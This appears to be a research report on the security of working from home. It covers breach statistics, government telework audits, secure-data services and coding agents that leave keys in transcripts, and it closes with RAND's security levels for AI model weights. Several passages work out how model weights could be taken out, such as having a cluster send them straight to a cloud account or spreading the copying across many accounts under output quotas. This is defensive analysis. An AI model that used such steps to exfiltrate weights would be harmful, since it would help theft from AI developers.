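The 46% is the share of infected machines with company logins that were unmanaged, not the share of unmanaged machines that were infected. We can't tell from it whether unmanaged machines are riskier without knowing how many of each kind people use for work. Suppose that, of 1,000 infected machines with company logins, 460 are unmanaged and 540 are managed. If staff use nine managed machines for every unmanaged one, an unmanaged machine is nearly eight times as likely to be infected. If they use equal numbers, managed machines are slightly more likely to be infected.

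Equal numbers are plausible. In Oxford University's 2022 survey, more than half of workers used only personal devices when working at home. But that survey covered a different population, so its results can't be used to fill in the missing number.

The figure shows that criminals regularly obtain work passwords from unmanaged machines, but it can't show how many of those passwords still worked or led to a break-in.

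### The cost of breaches linked to remote work

IBM, which sells security services, publishes an annual study of the cost of data breaches, based for many years on research by the Ponemon Institute. In the 2021 edition, breaches in which remote work was a factor cost an average of $4.96 million, compared with $3.89 million for the others. This difference does not by itself show that remote work adds about $1 million to the cost of a breach.

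The comparison doesn't support that reading, because the two groups of companies probably differed in other ways. Suppose a breach costs a bank $6 million and a retailer $3 million, wherever their staff work. Banks have more jobs that people can do from home, so suppose they account for two-thirds of the breaches linked to remote work and one-third of the rest. The average cost is then $5 million for breaches linked to remote work and $4 million for the others. Remote work has no effect on cost in this example, yet the gap is almost as large as IBM's.

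Remote work could still raise the cost of a breach. A security team may need longer to examine a laptop at an employee's home than one in the office, and an employer can't easily examine a private computer. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare similar breaches at similar companies. They would also need a consistent test of whether remote work was "a factor", since a company that has just switched to remote work may be quick to blame it.

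IBM's figure also covers every other way remote work can contribute to a breach, such as a badly configured VPN, so it is not an estimate of the cost of copies in personal storage.

### Copies that nobody reports

Detailed accounts of these five cases exist because all of them ended badly or nearly did. When an employee emails herself a spreadsheet, finishes the work and deletes it, nobody publishes a report. The cases therefore illustrate how harm happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

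A harmful copy also has to be noticed, traced and reported before the public hears of it. Suppose staff at a group of companies make a million copies in a year, and 100 of these cause harm. The employers notice 50 of the incidents, trace 20 to a copy in personal storage, and publish accounts of five. A reader sees only those five harmful cases. She would see the same five if the 100 harmful copies were among ten thousand or a hundred million, although the risk per copy would be very different.

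Harmful copies can go uncounted at any of these stages. Okta might have taken much longer to notice its intruder if its customers had not been watching their own systems closely. LastPass never learned how the attacker got into its developer's laptop, so if a personal account was involved, no count of such cases will include it. Computer Weekly reported that Cisco knew about its break-in in May 2022 but disclosed it only in August, after its name appeared on a criminal group's website. Cisco might have disclosed it anyway, but other companies may well stay silent if nobody exposes them.

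The known cases leave out harmless copies, which makes copying look more dangerous than it is, but they also leave out harm that was never discovered or published, which makes it look safer. The missing harmless copies almost certainly far outnumber the missing harmful ones, given how many people said in surveys that they keep work files on their own devices or in personal accounts. But a few of the missing harmful cases could be very harmful, so the total harm could be large even if only a small share of copies cause any.

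The published cases also over-represent organisations that have to explain what went wrong. VA answers to Congress, and the three companies have business customers who expect an explanation. A small firm that loses a client list through a former employee's Dropbox may never find out, and if it did, it might have no reason to tell anyone outside the firm.

The VA employee took data home for about three years before the burglary. If the burglars had overlooked the hard drive, his copies would probably never have appeared in any report. To estimate how often such copies cause harm, researchers would have to record what work data employees like him keep at home before anything goes wrong, then follow up several years later.

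## Which arrangements let people work from home without keeping copies?

An employer can prefer a way of working that leaves fewer stray copies even if it doesn't know how often those copies cause harm. Suppose the analyst now has to turn a dataset with the details of 200,000 customers into one chart for a report. The chart shows only averages, so anyone can see it, but the dataset must stay private. She could do the job on a managed laptop, in approved cloud storage, through a remote desktop or at approved premises. These options differ mainly in where the dataset is stored while she works.

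### A managed laptop

Her employer gives her a laptop with an encrypted disk. She copies the dataset onto it and makes the chart in her usual software, which runs at the laptop's full speed and doesn't need a connection. She now has a copy at home, but in storage the employer administers.

Encryption scrambles the disk so that nobody can read it without a key, which the laptop releases when the user logs in. A burglar who takes the laptop while it is switched off can't read the data. If the Veterans Affairs employee had kept his files on an encrypted disk, the 2006 theft would probably have been a minor loss.

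Once she has logged in, though, any program she runs, including malware, can read the disk. Encryption also doesn't stop her from emailing the dataset to herself, copying it to a USB drive or printing it. The employer has to block each of those routes separately, and people who need a blocked route may find another way.

Home printing is one example. *Evaluation of Access to Department of Defense Information Technology and Communications* (US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, 2021) reports the results of an August 2020 survey of military and civilian staff about working from home. In total, 56,057 people replied, about a fifth of those invited. Most of those who teleworked used a government laptop, and the department did not allow them to connect a personal printer to it. Yet 9,666 people, about one in five of the teleworkers, used a personal printer for official business.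 Only 2,758 said they needed a government printer, and most of those requests were still unmet five months after the move home.

Supplying laptops can also take time. In March 2020, the Navy had about 132,000 people without one, who needed to take their office desktops home to do all their work.

### Approved cloud storage

The employer could instead keep the dataset in its own cloud account, so the analyst doesn't need her private one. She can open the dataset from anywhere and share it by sending a colleague a link. The employer can see who opened it and revoke her access.

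If an employee works entirely in the browser, little remains on her device. But browser software may be slow with a 200,000-row file, so she might well download it, which leaves a copy on whatever machine she is using. Approved storage keeps the original in the right place but doesn't control copies made from it.

In April 2020 the Defense Department approved a temporary cloud service for meetings, chat and shared documents, which staff could use from personal computers. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Maintaining Cybersecurity in the Coronavirus Disease–2019 Telework Environment* (2021) found that the service had no control to stop people from storing sensitive unclassified information on those computers.

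The service's technical director said that blocking storage on personal computers would have blocked it on government computers too. The auditors replied that people with government computers had other approved tools for exchanging sensitive files. The department was also monitoring for unusual activity, such as transfers of more than 700 files, but saving a single dataset at home would not have triggered an alert. The department's chief information officer said he would order the missing controls.

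The auditors worried that sensitive files could end up on home computers, because a million users were exchanging about 1.65 million messages a day. They did not report finding any such files there. They checked only the paperwork of a sample of 153 teleworkers, and found that nine had no approved telework agreement and 15 had not completed the required training.

Some cloud services can treat managed and unmanaged devices differently. For example, a Microsoft setting lets people on unmanaged devices view documents but not download them. With that setting, the analyst could still read the dataset on her own laptop, but she would have to make the chart with the tools available in the browser.

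### A remote desktop

With a remote desktop, the dataset and the charting software stay on the employer's server, and the analyst's own device shows only a picture of the screen. When she saves the chart, it goes into a folder on the same server.

The Defense Logistics Agency uses a version called a virtual desktop, in which a server creates a desktop for each session. According to the audit, the server usually discards that desktop when the session ends, so the next user starts with a clean one. The auditors considered this particularly helpful on personal computers, which are less likely to meet the department's security requirements.

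A remote desktop can be faster than working on a local file because the analyst doesn't have to download the data first. The University of Plymouth's *Security and Usage Policy for ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* gives a minimum connection speed of 2.8 megabits per second for remote work on official statistics. At that speed, a one-gigabyte dataset would take about 48 minutes to download. However, every click on a remote desktop has to travel to the server and back, and the analyst can't work if the connection fails.

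For a remote desktop to prevent copies, the employer must also switch off any features that let users copy files to their own device, print at home or paste text out of the session. Even then, the analyst can photograph the screen, and other people in her home may be able to read it. If she logs in from a private computer, malware on it could record her password, as happened to the LastPass engineer.

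An ordinary institution can expand remote desktop access quickly. *Implementing Home Office Work at a Large Psychiatric University Hospital in Switzerland* (Krückl, Moeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital in Basel with more than 1,200 employees. The hospital already had a remote desktop that worked on many kinds of device, and the number of people using it grew from fewer than 100 to almost 400 during the pandemic. According to the hospital's chief information officer, the main difficulties were the extra load on the system and missing applications.

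Staff seem to have coped fairly well. Of the 200 employees who completed a survey, 69 had worked from home at least some of the time. Of the 49 who answered a question about their home account, 46 had received it promptly, and 50 of 65 had the equipment they needed. However, 83 of 170 said the IT help desk was not available as usual.

Krückl and colleagues did not measure copying, and the hospital deleted detailed access records after 30 days. It also offered webmail, which in many set-ups lets people save attachments to their own devices. The study therefore shows that use of an existing remote desktop can grow quickly, but not that staff stopped keeping files at home.

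### Checking what leaves

A trusted research environment is a secure computing service where approved researchers analyse sensitive data but cannot freely take it out. In most of them, researchers work through a remote desktop. Unlike with an ordinary remote desktop, a person checks each result before it leaves the environment.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's national statistics agency, runs the Secure Research Service. It follows the Five Safes framework: safe people, projects, settings, outputs and data. Trained researchers work through a secure system, for an approved purpose, using data without names or addresses, and staff check the results.

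Suppose the analyst wants to chart average pay by town and occupation using data held there. One bar represents the only three dentists in a small town. If two of them know each other's pay, they can work out the third's from the average. ONS therefore requires researchers to submit the number of people each result is based on, and generally expects at least ten. The analyst could combine the dentists with other health workers and submit the chart again.

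During the pandemic, ONS warned that a check could take up to five working days because it was giving priority to work on COVID-19. Researchers also had to use the software ONS had installed, and could not add packages from public code libraries such as GitHub. A chart that the analyst could make in an afternoon on her laptop might take more than a week.

Researchers can ask to take out interim results to write up or discuss with their project team. They must destroy these files when the project ends. ONS relies on them to do this, though it can withdraw the accreditation of anyone who doesn't. Unlike with an ordinary download, staff have already checked that the results don't identify anyone.

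### Approved premises

The strictest arrangement requires the analyst to travel to a room that the data's owner has approved. ONS has such rooms in Hampshire and South Wales, open on weekdays from nine to four. Universities also host SafePods, which *Home and remote access* (Ritchie, 2024) describes as metal boxes about a third the size of a shipping container, with biometric door locks and security cameras. There were 21, and researchers sometimes had to book weeks ahead.

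In a SafePod, family members can't read the analyst's screen, and the cameras make photographing it riskier. But she can't spend a spare half-hour on her chart at home in the evening, or share her screen to show a draft to a colleague elsewhere.

Researchers who must work in approved premises also lose access to data when those premises close. In 2020 ADR UK, a partnership that supports research using government records, announced that Scotland's secure rooms had shut, leaving researchers without access for the time being. Data owners then had to decide whether to allow temporary remote access.

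Requiring people to work on site doesn't prevent copying unless something also stops them from taking files out. A ban on working from home gives someone like Nghia Pho, who took Top Secret files home to work on them, a reason to make copies.

| Arrangement | Where the dataset rests | What the analyst can do | What she loses | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed laptop | On the laptop's encrypted disk | Work at full speed, even offline | Freedom to use her own machine and software | The unlocked laptop, printouts, any route the employer hasn't blocked |
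| Approved cloud storage | In the employer's account, plus any downloads | Open and share the file from anywhere | Little, unless the employer blocks downloads | Copies on private devices |
| Remote desktop | On the employer's server | Use the software installed there | Offline work and sometimes speed | The visible screen and her password |
| Approved premises | On a server she reaches from a secure room | Use the software installed there, during opening hours | Travel time, flexible hours and easy collaboration | What she remembers or carries out |

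### What Britain's data services allowed from home

Before the pandemic, some researchers could reach the ONS service from their employer's office, but ONS did not usually allow access from home because of concerns about data security. In March 2020 it closed its secure rooms and began making exceptions.

At first, home access to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) Secure Research Service was for research important to the current operation of government and public services. ONS and the data's owners decided each case. Researchers had to be in the UK, use a computer supplied by their employer, connect through the employer's VPN and sign an extended set of security procedures. Their employers also had to accept liability for misuse (South, 2021, *ONS Secure Research Service (SRS) update*). ONS acknowledged that its policy would delay some research.

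The UK Data Service, based at the University of Essex, provides data for social and economic research and began allowing home access in late March. The UK Data Service's *COVID-19* describes this as relaxing one protection while giving data owners more assurance through others. The UK Data Service (2021) set nine conditions for using its most sensitive data from home. Researchers had to access the data only through a connection to an office computer, with no other programs or websites open. Both computers needed current security updates and antivirus software. Researchers also needed to have completed security training within the past year and had to make sure that nobody else in the household could see the screen.

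These conditions seem to have allowed private computers. In *Working with Special Licence and Secure Lab data at home*, the University of Westminster told its researchers to confirm that their "home PC/laptop" was up to date. The private machine would have shown the screen of the office computer, which in turn showed the screen of the data service, so no dataset needed to reach the home.

Researchers can still work from home, but UK Data Service's *SecureLab working from home* now requires them to use a device that their institution owns and manages. This stricter rule is a sensible correction, because a private computer can expose a password even if it never holds a file.

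Organisations with an agreement for remote access to the ONS service increased from four in March 2020 to 81 in 2021, when around 200 projects were using remote access, many of them from home (O'Donnell 2021, *Remote access to secure data in the ONS Secure Research Service (SRS)*). The service had just over 600 live projects at about that time. By the end of 2022, 110 organisations had agreements, according to ONS's *2022 SRS Year in Review*.

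In 2022 ONS decided to make home access permanent where data owners agreed. Home access had "operated successfully for more than two years", according to ONS's *Take part in User Research for the Integrated Data Service*. Some owners still refuse. Under the current rules in ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service*, a project that includes even one dataset restricted to secure rooms can't use any of its data from home. Researchers who work at home must be at an address they have registered, and may use a phone only to receive login codes.

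Ritchie interviewed Britain's secure data services in 2022 and found that every service with remote access had added home access during the pandemic and kept it. He concludes that there is "no evidence for an increase in risk", which is encouraging because hundreds of projects had used sensitive data remotely by then. But he relies partly on the absence of reported problems, and a service cannot detect someone photographing a screen at home. He also argues for making home access the default. The evidence about stray datasets is stronger than the evidence about what people in the household might have seen, because the system prevents researchers from downloading datasets.

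### Classified work

Some US defence staff did classified work from home in 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory said its SecureView program gave people remote access to classified networks through virtual desktops. Aerospace America reported that the laptops did little more than connect to the network and that users could not save anything to the hard drive.

Remote access to classified work was harder to expand than ordinary telework. In Federal News Network's *DoD, IC juggling telework, workforce flexibilities to accomplish classified work*, an official said the Defense Department moved unclassified work home in about 60 days but took much longer to meet demand at the secret level. It first had to find the dozen or so programs that already offered classified remote access, because nobody had a central list.

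In the Defense Department's survey, 4,755 part-time teleworkers said they had still returned to their worksite because they needed classified information or systems. The experience shows that people can do some highly sensitive work at home if their equipment can't keep files, but not that all classified work is suitable. These accounts also don't measure how well the arrangement protected the information on the screen.

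### Does a good approved route reduce copying?

People who copy files often say they do it because the approved tool is slow or there isn't one, so a better tool should reduce copying. A university could test this by offering its own storage to some staff before other, similar staff, and comparing how many research files each group put in private Dropbox accounts before and after the first group got it. The organisations described here provide much less direct evidence.

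The Defense Department's survey suggests that people can turn to outside services even when their employer provides the tools they need. Among people who used an outside video service such as Zoom, 65% said the department had given them every application they needed. The most common reasons for using outside services included slow government computers or networks and easier collaboration.

Approved tools may still have made a difference. Of about 48,000 teleworkers, 5,922 said they had lacked file-sharing applications, the most common gap, so the share of all teleworkers with everything they needed was probably well above the 65% among those who used an outside service. If that share was 80%, and 100 in every 1,000 teleworkers used an outside service, then about 8% of those with every application used one (65 of 800), compared with about 18% of those who lacked something (35 of 200). On these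 assumptions, people without the right tools were more than twice as likely to use an outside service.

The department's networks improved a great deal while people were at home. The share of respondents with many connection problems fell from 13.8% in the first two weeks to 2.8% in August. At the Defense Contract Management Agency, only 4,000 of 9,200 teleworkers could connect at first, and by July all of them could. But the survey's question about outside services covered the whole period, so the answers can't be used to tell whether people stopped using them as the network got faster. Using an outside service for a video call also doesn't necessarily leave a copy of anything.

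Some of the people Ritchie interviewed said that researchers asked to take out fewer results once they could work from home. This makes sense, because members of a project team who can share a screen can discuss a draft chart without each having a copy. Ritchie gives no figures, and staff would have checked these files anyway. Still, making the secure system more convenient seems to have reduced the number of files leaving it.

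Netskope's figures on AI accounts are harder to interpret. The share of AI users with personal accounts fell as approved accounts spread. This could mean that approved tools replaced private ones, or that the approved accounts mostly went to people who were new to AI.

Overall, it seems likely that a fast and complete approved route reduces copying, but none of this evidence shows by how much.

### Do strict systems create new workarounds?

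A system that prevents copying may also irritate people enough that they look for ways around it. ONS's users have said that its closed environment makes it difficult to work together. Ritchie found that the services which provide virtual desktops all let accredited researchers share screens with each other but had no formal policy on it, an arrangement he calls "don't ask, don't tell". The services expected researchers to share screens even if it were banned, and couldn't have monitored a ban.

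He makes a similar objection to rules that tie researchers to one home address. Someone visiting another university or working in a private hotel room may find such a rule excessive and ignore it, though he had no data on how often this happens. He would rather services require a private place and a secure connection, wherever the researcher is. ONS still insists on the registered address. The University of Surrey's *Security Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2024) also limits researchers to home or office rooms and rules out cafés, trains and airport lounges.

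The objection is a good reason to drop rules that add little protection, but it is a weaker argument against remote desktops. The risk from a workaround depends largely on whether it leaves a copy of the data behind. If a researcher shares her screen with an unauthorised colleague, he may learn something he shouldn't, which could be serious. But neither of them has the dataset when the session ends, so a burglar can't steal it years later and a cloud service can't copy it to a new laptop. If the analyst gets around a slow VPN by downloading a spreadsheet to her own computer, the file can later be stolen or copied in those ways.

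Researchers also have more to lose than the analyst with the deadline. Those who break the UK Data Service's rules may lose access to the data, research funding or, in the worst cases, their freedom (Ife and Clarke, 2025, *Homeworking for Special Licence and Secure Access Data*). Surrey bans researchers from its secure suites for six months if they fail to report a suspected breach within 24 hours. Ritchie thinks researchers protect screen sharing because they know how much they would lose without it. But the threat of losing access could also discourage people from reporting mistakes, which may be why Surrey has a separate penalty for failing to report them.

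These users are also unusually well trained and have a narrow task. About 1,900 researchers were actively using the ONS service in 2025, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), and each had chosen to go through accreditation to reach particular data. An office worker who needs 30 different files in a day would probably be much less patient with the same controls.

Checking every output would be impractical in most offices too. ONS cleared 2,000 outputs in 2020, or about eight per working day. A company whose 1,000 employees each sent out ten attachments a day would have 10,000 a day to check. It could reserve remote desktops and human checks for its most sensitive datasets, and give staff managed laptops and approved storage for the rest.

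## What would an AI researcher working from home be likely to copy?

An AI researcher working from home would probably copy code, notes, results and passwords, much as any other programmer would. The full weights of a large model are the least likely to end up on her laptop, because they are slow to copy and almost useless there.

Suppose a researcher trains models on her company's cluster, a large group of linked computers in a data centre, and works from home two days a week. The table lists what she might handle in a normal week, with example sizes and an honest reason to want each item at home. The last column shows how long each would take to upload from home at 40 megabits per second.

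| Material | Why she might want it at home | Example size | Time to upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights of a large model | To examine parts of the model while the cluster is busy | 1 TB | 56 hours |
| Small test model | To try an idea without waiting for the cluster | 14 GB | 47 minutes |
| Fine-tuning add-on | To compare two versions of a model's behaviour | 200 MB | 40 seconds |
| Evaluation results | To read the model's answers and draw charts | 40 MB | 8 seconds |
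| Experiment logs | To find out why a training run failed overnight | 20 MB | 4 seconds |
| Training code | To fix a bug on a train or in her own editor | 2 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| Internal documents, such as a training recipe | To prepare for a meeting | 50 KB | 0.01 seconds |
| Access key | To connect to the cluster at all | 100 bytes | Too short to notice |

A fine-tuning add-on is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. An access key is a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password.

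### How far size protects a model

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Uploading it takes about 56 hours at 40 megabits per second, or 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each is 14 gigabytes, which takes 47 minutes to upload on the slower connection and less than two minutes on the faster one.

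Slow home broadband is a poor defence against a researcher who means to take a model. Her upload speed matters if she sends a file from home to a personal cloud account, but fetching a file from the cluster depends on her download speed, which is often much higher. She may not need her home connection for the transfer at all, because she can type a command at home that makes the cluster send the file straight to a cloud account. At 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte would arrive in about 13 minutes unless her employer blocked the transfer.

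The researcher is unlikely to copy the largest models casually, mainly because she couldn't do much with a copy. A computer normally has to hold most of a model in memory to run it at a useful speed, and a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory has room for about 6% of this one. It is far easier to leave the model on the cluster and send it questions. The 14-gigabyte model fits on a good laptop, and running it there could save her an afternoon of waiting in the cluster's queue.

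Size discourages casual copying of the largest models, but not of small models, code, notes or keys. Some of these small items can be more valuable than they look. For example, the company may have trained a small test model with the same unpublished methods as its large one. An add-on is useless without the model it belongs to, but that is little protection if anybody can download that model.

### Why methods are harder to keep in one place

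A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and let researchers use them there, but it can't do this with everything its researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new way of cleaning training data. The same insight may exist in code on a developer's drive, internal documentation, a chat thread and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

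Some insights are also short enough to pass on in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Experts whom RAND consulted said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Longer insights are harder to remember but almost as easy to copy as short ones. Nobody could memorise a complete custom training system, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but 50,000 lines of 40 characters each take up only 2 megabytes, the size of the training code in the table.

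Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect less secure copies to turn up on researchers' personal devices, in email attachments and chat logs, in abandoned versions of code and in drafts of conference talks. They also note that home offices may lack the physical security of company buildings, and that laptops with research code on them travel with their owners. Their list covers possible locations and isn't based on a count of actual copies.

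They also cite a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute at 46 companies, in which hired hackers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91% of attempts. The experiment took place on company premises, so it shows how easy it is to read an unguarded screen but doesn't show that the risk is greater at home. A researcher who lives alone may well be safer from onlookers at home than in an open-plan office.

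The harm from a leaked method depends on who gets it. Someone with stolen weights can run the model without further research, but a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, who can then use it in successive models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead of a rival's needs about a third as much computing power for the same result.

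### Where academic researchers keep their files

EPFL Library's *Research Data Management Survey 2023* (2025) covers researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. Of the 231 people who said where they stored research data or code, "even temporarily", 66% named a laptop or tablet, 61% code-sharing platforms such as GitHub, 59% the university's servers, 48% cloud storage and 29% external drives.

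Of 202 people who answered a question about how they handle their files, 97 set their own rules, 17 had no rules, and only 8 followed rules set by the institution.

These habits were probably harmless in most cases, since 145 of the 202 people did not work with personal or sensitive data. The survey doesn't show how much of the storage was personal. It didn't ask who owned the laptops, and its cloud option combined Swiss academic services with commercial ones such as Google Drive. Fewer than 4% of the 6,879 people invited took part, and those who care about managing data may have been more likely to answer. Only 30 respondents came from the school of computer and communication sciences.

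In the next survey, 67% of respondents used institutional storage, the most common choice, and 64% used code-sharing platforms, according to EPFL's *First insights from the Research Data Management Survey 2025*. But 28% of those who used a code-sharing platform, or about 18% of all respondents, did not also use institutional storage. Some of this group may have used EPFL's own code-sharing service, in which case their code stayed on storage the university administers.

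Researchers with less institutional support have to arrange more of their own storage and equipment. Nakitare, Mathangani and Kamau (2026), in *From data neglect to data respect*, studied six Kenyan universities. None had dedicated computing infrastructure for research data or a policy on managing it, and how data was managed depended mainly on individual initiative. A shortage of suitable storage and equipment may also help explain why 74% of the education and research staff in the small European questionnaire of 2020 used personal or unmanaged machines.

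AI companies can afford laptops and storage, so their staff have less need to use their own. A researcher who joins one straight from a doctorate may still have the habit of keeping a working copy of everything on her own laptop and deciding for herself where to store each file.

### What coding agents leave on a laptop

A researcher can now also end up with copies without saving anything themselves, because many coding agents store a record of their actions on the machine where they run. These agents are AI programs that read and edit files and run commands for the user.

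Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, is one example. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves whatever passes through its tools in a transcript on disk, including file contents, command output and pasted text. The transcripts are not encrypted. The program deletes them after 30 days by default, but it keeps transcripts of Claude desktop app sessions indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. Users can shorten the 30-day period, turn transcripts off or block the agent from reading files that contain passwords.

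Suppose the researcher asks an agent on her laptop to find out why last night's training run failed. The agent connects to the cluster, prints 200 lines of the log, opens the training code and reads a page of notes on the method. After she closes the session, the transcript on her laptop still contains all of this material, even though she downloaded no files herself. If her employer manages the laptop, the material is still in storage the employer administers, but if the laptop is her own, it has moved to personal storage. If she also backs up her whole disk to a private drive, the backup may keep the material long after the 30 days are over. If she had run the agent on the cluster instead, the transcript would have stayed there.

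Other agents keep similar records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw stores its full history of conversations and tool use in local files, along with keys for the AI services it uses. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that two AI code editors, Cursor and Windsurf, saved conversation logs with permissions that let any user of the computer read them. Both products may have changed since that test in April 2025.

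Access keys are a particular problem because coding agents repeat them. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions with a coding agent on the workstation of one author, a developer at Intel. Sixteen sessions contained text that looked like a password or key, in 1,326 records altogether. Only 44 of those records were prompts written by the developer, and the rest were the agent's messages and the commands it ran. The 208 clearest matches came from five different keys, so each key appeared about 40 times on average. An agent can therefore leave dozens of copies of a key that its owner never made. These figures come from one person using one product, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

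A key can also get into a transcript without the user typing it to the agent. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a case in which an agent listed the programs running on a computer while looking for a fault. One program was an experiment, and the command used to start it contained a key for an AI service. The key therefore appeared in the list and in the transcript sent to the agent's provider.

Many agents also store the keys they need for their own work. *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), an article from the security vendor Netwrix, covers 14 popular AI tools and reports that many keep keys as plain text in predictable places in the user's home folder. Malware on a private laptop could find the keys by checking those places.

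Some of these files end up in public. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of GitHub that found 24,008 passwords and keys in public configuration files for connecting AI agents to other services. Of these, 2,117 still worked.

Keys also weaken the protection that large models get from being too big to copy easily. An intruder who finds a key to the cluster on a researcher's laptop may be able to read the weights on the cluster, even if the researcher never copied them.

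### How far the office studies apply

No survey or telemetry described so far gives separate figures for research staff at AI companies. RAND's report doesn't either, because it is based on a review of published work and the judgement of 20 experts, who rated how feasible different ways of stealing insights were. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention a 2025 US indictment of a technology company's former employee over uploads of proprietary technical information, but a case of alleged theft by one person doesn't show how often researchers copy things to get their work done. AI companies that monitor their laptops may have their own counts.

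The percentages from office workers are a poor guide to what AI researchers do. In Oxford University's 2022 survey, 55% of workers used only personal devices at home, but a researcher whose employer spends millions on computing will almost certainly have a company laptop. Her main work already runs on a remote cluster, and for the heaviest jobs this approved route is also the fastest. The analyst with the slow VPN saved an hour by downloading her spreadsheet, but a researcher who moved a large training job to her laptop would lose weeks, if it ran at all.

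For lighter work, reading notes on a personal tablet or trying a new coding tool can tempt a researcher just as much as downloading a spreadsheet tempted the analyst, and for the same reasons. Source code was already the most common type of material in the data rule violations that Netskope and Verizon recorded for AI tools.

Researchers also differ from most office staff in ways that could increase copying. They can write a short script that copies a folder every night, or find a way around a blocked website. They often need to install unfamiliar software, so locking down their machines as tightly as an accountant's would slow their research. Many come from an academic culture that values sharing.

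Technical skill probably does help with obvious mistakes, but it didn't save the LastPass engineer from an outdated program on a home computer.

The reasons people give for copying therefore seem to apply to AI researchers much better than the rates of copying do. A slow cluster connection or a missing tool should lead researchers to copy code and notes, as it does elsewhere. But HP's 5% and Huddle's 43% are not reliable estimates of how many AI researchers keep work files on private machines or in personal accounts. The true share could be lower, because their equipment is better, or higher, because much of what they handle is small and useful on a laptop.

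## From where, and on which machines, can researchers work with sensitive models?

A single rule on working from home is likely to be too strict for an AI researcher's notes or too loose for the model, because the notes would do little harm on a home laptop and the model could do a great deal. The most detailed public proposals start with the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), sorts security measures into five levels, and a group of engineers and security specialists has since drafted a standard for the highest one. Neither document has legal force or is mainly about home working, but both include rules on which machines people may use and where.

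### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers a system could probably withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should also stop criminal syndicates and a company's disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

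The measures draw on published work and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. RAND presents them as benchmarks to inform security teams, not as a standard that companies must meet. The table shows how they apply to laptops, remote access and copies.

| Level | Staff machines and remote access | Where the weights may be |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Each person has an assigned device, which others may not share | Mostly with a cloud provider, but other copies may exist |
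| SL2 | Remote access to weights only through a VPN; no personal use of work devices; no unprotected Wi-Fi | On servers only |
| SL3 | Only devices that meet the security policy may join the network | In a few central places, where staff can't make extra copies |
| SL4 | Stripped-down devices for sensitive access; no laptops or phones near the weights | In physically separate set-ups with hardware limits on outgoing data |
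| SL5 | In-person work on the isolated network, never alone | On an isolated network, or in tamper-proof devices that run the model without releasing its weights |

At SL1, companies trust employees to keep sensitive information on company devices, networks and cloud accounts. The benchmark does not prohibit keeping a copy of the weights on a work laptop.

Under SL2, "weights are stored exclusively on servers, not on local devices, such as laptops." A researcher can still reach the weights from home if she connects through a VPN and confirms her identity with a physical security key. She can also copy them from one company server to another. The ban on using work devices for personal activities would be harder to enforce, since 55% of employees in WatchGuard's survey of smaller firms said they did this.

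At SL3, the company's software checks a device before letting it onto the network. RAND writes that private devices "either cannot connect or a similar policy is enforced", so even at this level a private phone that passes the same checks could be acceptable. The checks also have to cover password vaults, or they leave the gap that LastPass's attacker used.

### Working on weights without being able to copy them

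SL3 also prohibits reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three other kinds of access for researchers.

A researcher can use functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts a question and returns only the model's answer. If she needs more freedom, she can run her own code in a secure environment that limits how much data can leave. For unrestricted work, she can go to a room whose computers have no outside connection and where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage.

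The output limit relies on the size of large models. In RAND's example, each researcher has a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, so one person would need 83 years to take out a 1-terabyte model. But an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts in the example could do it in 20 months.

The attacker might not need the whole model. Models often work reasonably well with only 4 bits per parameter, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. One researcher would still need about eight years to take out 100 gigabytes, but 50 accounts would need only two months. The quota is therefore a good defence against a single dishonest employee but a weak one against an intruder with many stolen accounts. A total limit of 1% of the model's size a year, which RAND also gives as an example, would be far stricter,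 because everyone together could take out only 10 gigabytes a year.

These restrictions affect ordinary research. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights, so it doesn't work with any of the controlled interfaces. Researchers would have to rewrite their tools or use them in the isolated room.

At SL3, RAND also recommends that, for work involving the weights, people view code through a web page instead of downloading it and periodically renew their permissions. Viewing code in a browser leaves much less on a laptop than a full copy of the project, but it also prevents people from fixing bugs offline.

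At SL4 the output limit moves into hardware, for instance through a cable that can carry only so much data. RAND gives 5% of the model's size per year as a possible limit. For a 1-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 characters of plain text a second. If a thousand employees used the model at once, each would get fewer than two characters a second, much slower than they could read. The company could compress the text or run more copies of the model, but each copy would be another place to steal the weights from.

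SL5 adds an explicit rule about place. Outside connections to the isolated network are allowed only for uses critical to running the model as a service, and all other interactions "are done locally and in person". Companies would still have to develop some of the technology, and RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

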